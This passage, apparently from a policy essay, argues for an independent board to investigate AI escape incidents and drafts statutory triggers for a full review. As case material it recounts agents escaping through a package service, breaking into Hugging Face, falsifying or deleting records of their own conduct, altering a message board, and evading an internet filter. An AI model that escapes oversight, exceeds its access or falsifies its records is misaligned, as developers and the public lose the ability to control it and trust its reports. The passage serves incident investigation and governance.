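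The shortage of experts is a harder objection to answer. Few people can interpret the behaviour of hundreds of cooperating agents, and AI companies hire many of them. *Trust but Verify* had 13 authors, one of whom has since joined Anthropic and another California's emergency office. An adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. A board could keep a small permanent staff and bring in specialists for each case, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. It would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, including a ban on investigating a recent employer, and these would further reduce the number of eligible investigators. In its first years, the board might have to choose between the best-qualified investigator and the most independent one.

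Outside review may be too slow. Aviation investigations often take a year or more, and an AI developer may replace a model twice in that time. METR published its findings 28 days after agreeing its terms, so a useful first account within a month is possible. But METR worked on seven narrow questions with a cooperative company, and an inquiry into what managers knew would take longer. The board should therefore publish preliminary findings after 30 days and issue urgent warnings at any time. Lessons about alerts, staffing and shared credentials will remain useful after the model is replaced.

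A company might also argue that compulsory investigation would end the goodwill that made METR's access possible. Some researchers might speak less freely to an official with a subpoena. But the access OpenAI gave voluntarily did not cover its safeguards or its own response, the subjects where the public most needed an outside opinion. Voluntary reviews could continue for smaller incidents.

### Which incidents should start a review

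A board has too few experts to investigate every escape. Only some events in the top tier, the tier that requires an immediate report, should automatically lead to a full investigation. For the rest of that tier, one or two investigators could check the developer's account against a sample of its logs within two weeks.

Three facts should turn that short check into a full investigation. If an outsider or luck stopped the event, all of the developer's own protections failed. If the model falsified records, the developer's account may be wrong even if its staff are honest. And if the event shares a cause with an earlier one, the first fix did not work or another developer has the same weakness. A statute could put this as follows:

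> (1) The board must investigate a top-tier event if:
>
> (a) chance, or someone outside the developer, stopped it;
>
> (b) a model falsified or deleted records of its own conduct; or
>
> (c) it shares a cause with an earlier reportable event at any developer.
>
> (2) The board may examine any earlier event, decision or safeguard that may have contributed, whatever its date.
>
> (3) The board may also investigate a limited number of events that a developer placed in a lower tier.

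Paragraph (2) lets the board choose the scope of the review but limits it to one incident, which addresses the concern about an open-ended search through a company's files. Paragraph (3) is included because the developer classifies its own events.

The Hugging Face break-in meets (a) and (b), and arguably (c), since agents had already escaped through the package service. The takeover of that service, which OpenAI discovered on July 5, meets (a) because it ended when the overloaded service failed. If an investigation had opened that week, investigators would have secured the message board before agents could alter it. They would also have had reason to interview the responders who had seen it on June 27, and might have passed what those responders knew to the leaders who didn't know it. It is impossible to say whether that would have happened in the six days before agents entered Hugging Face.

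The breaches during Irregular's tests would justify one joint investigation under (c), because the same misconfigured setup affected four developers. On the facts known so far, the September 20 escape past an internet filter would not trigger an investigation, because OpenAI's own reviewers stopped the run and no outside system was breached. The board could still choose to investigate it under (3), and the two-hour delay before anyone intervened would be a good reason.
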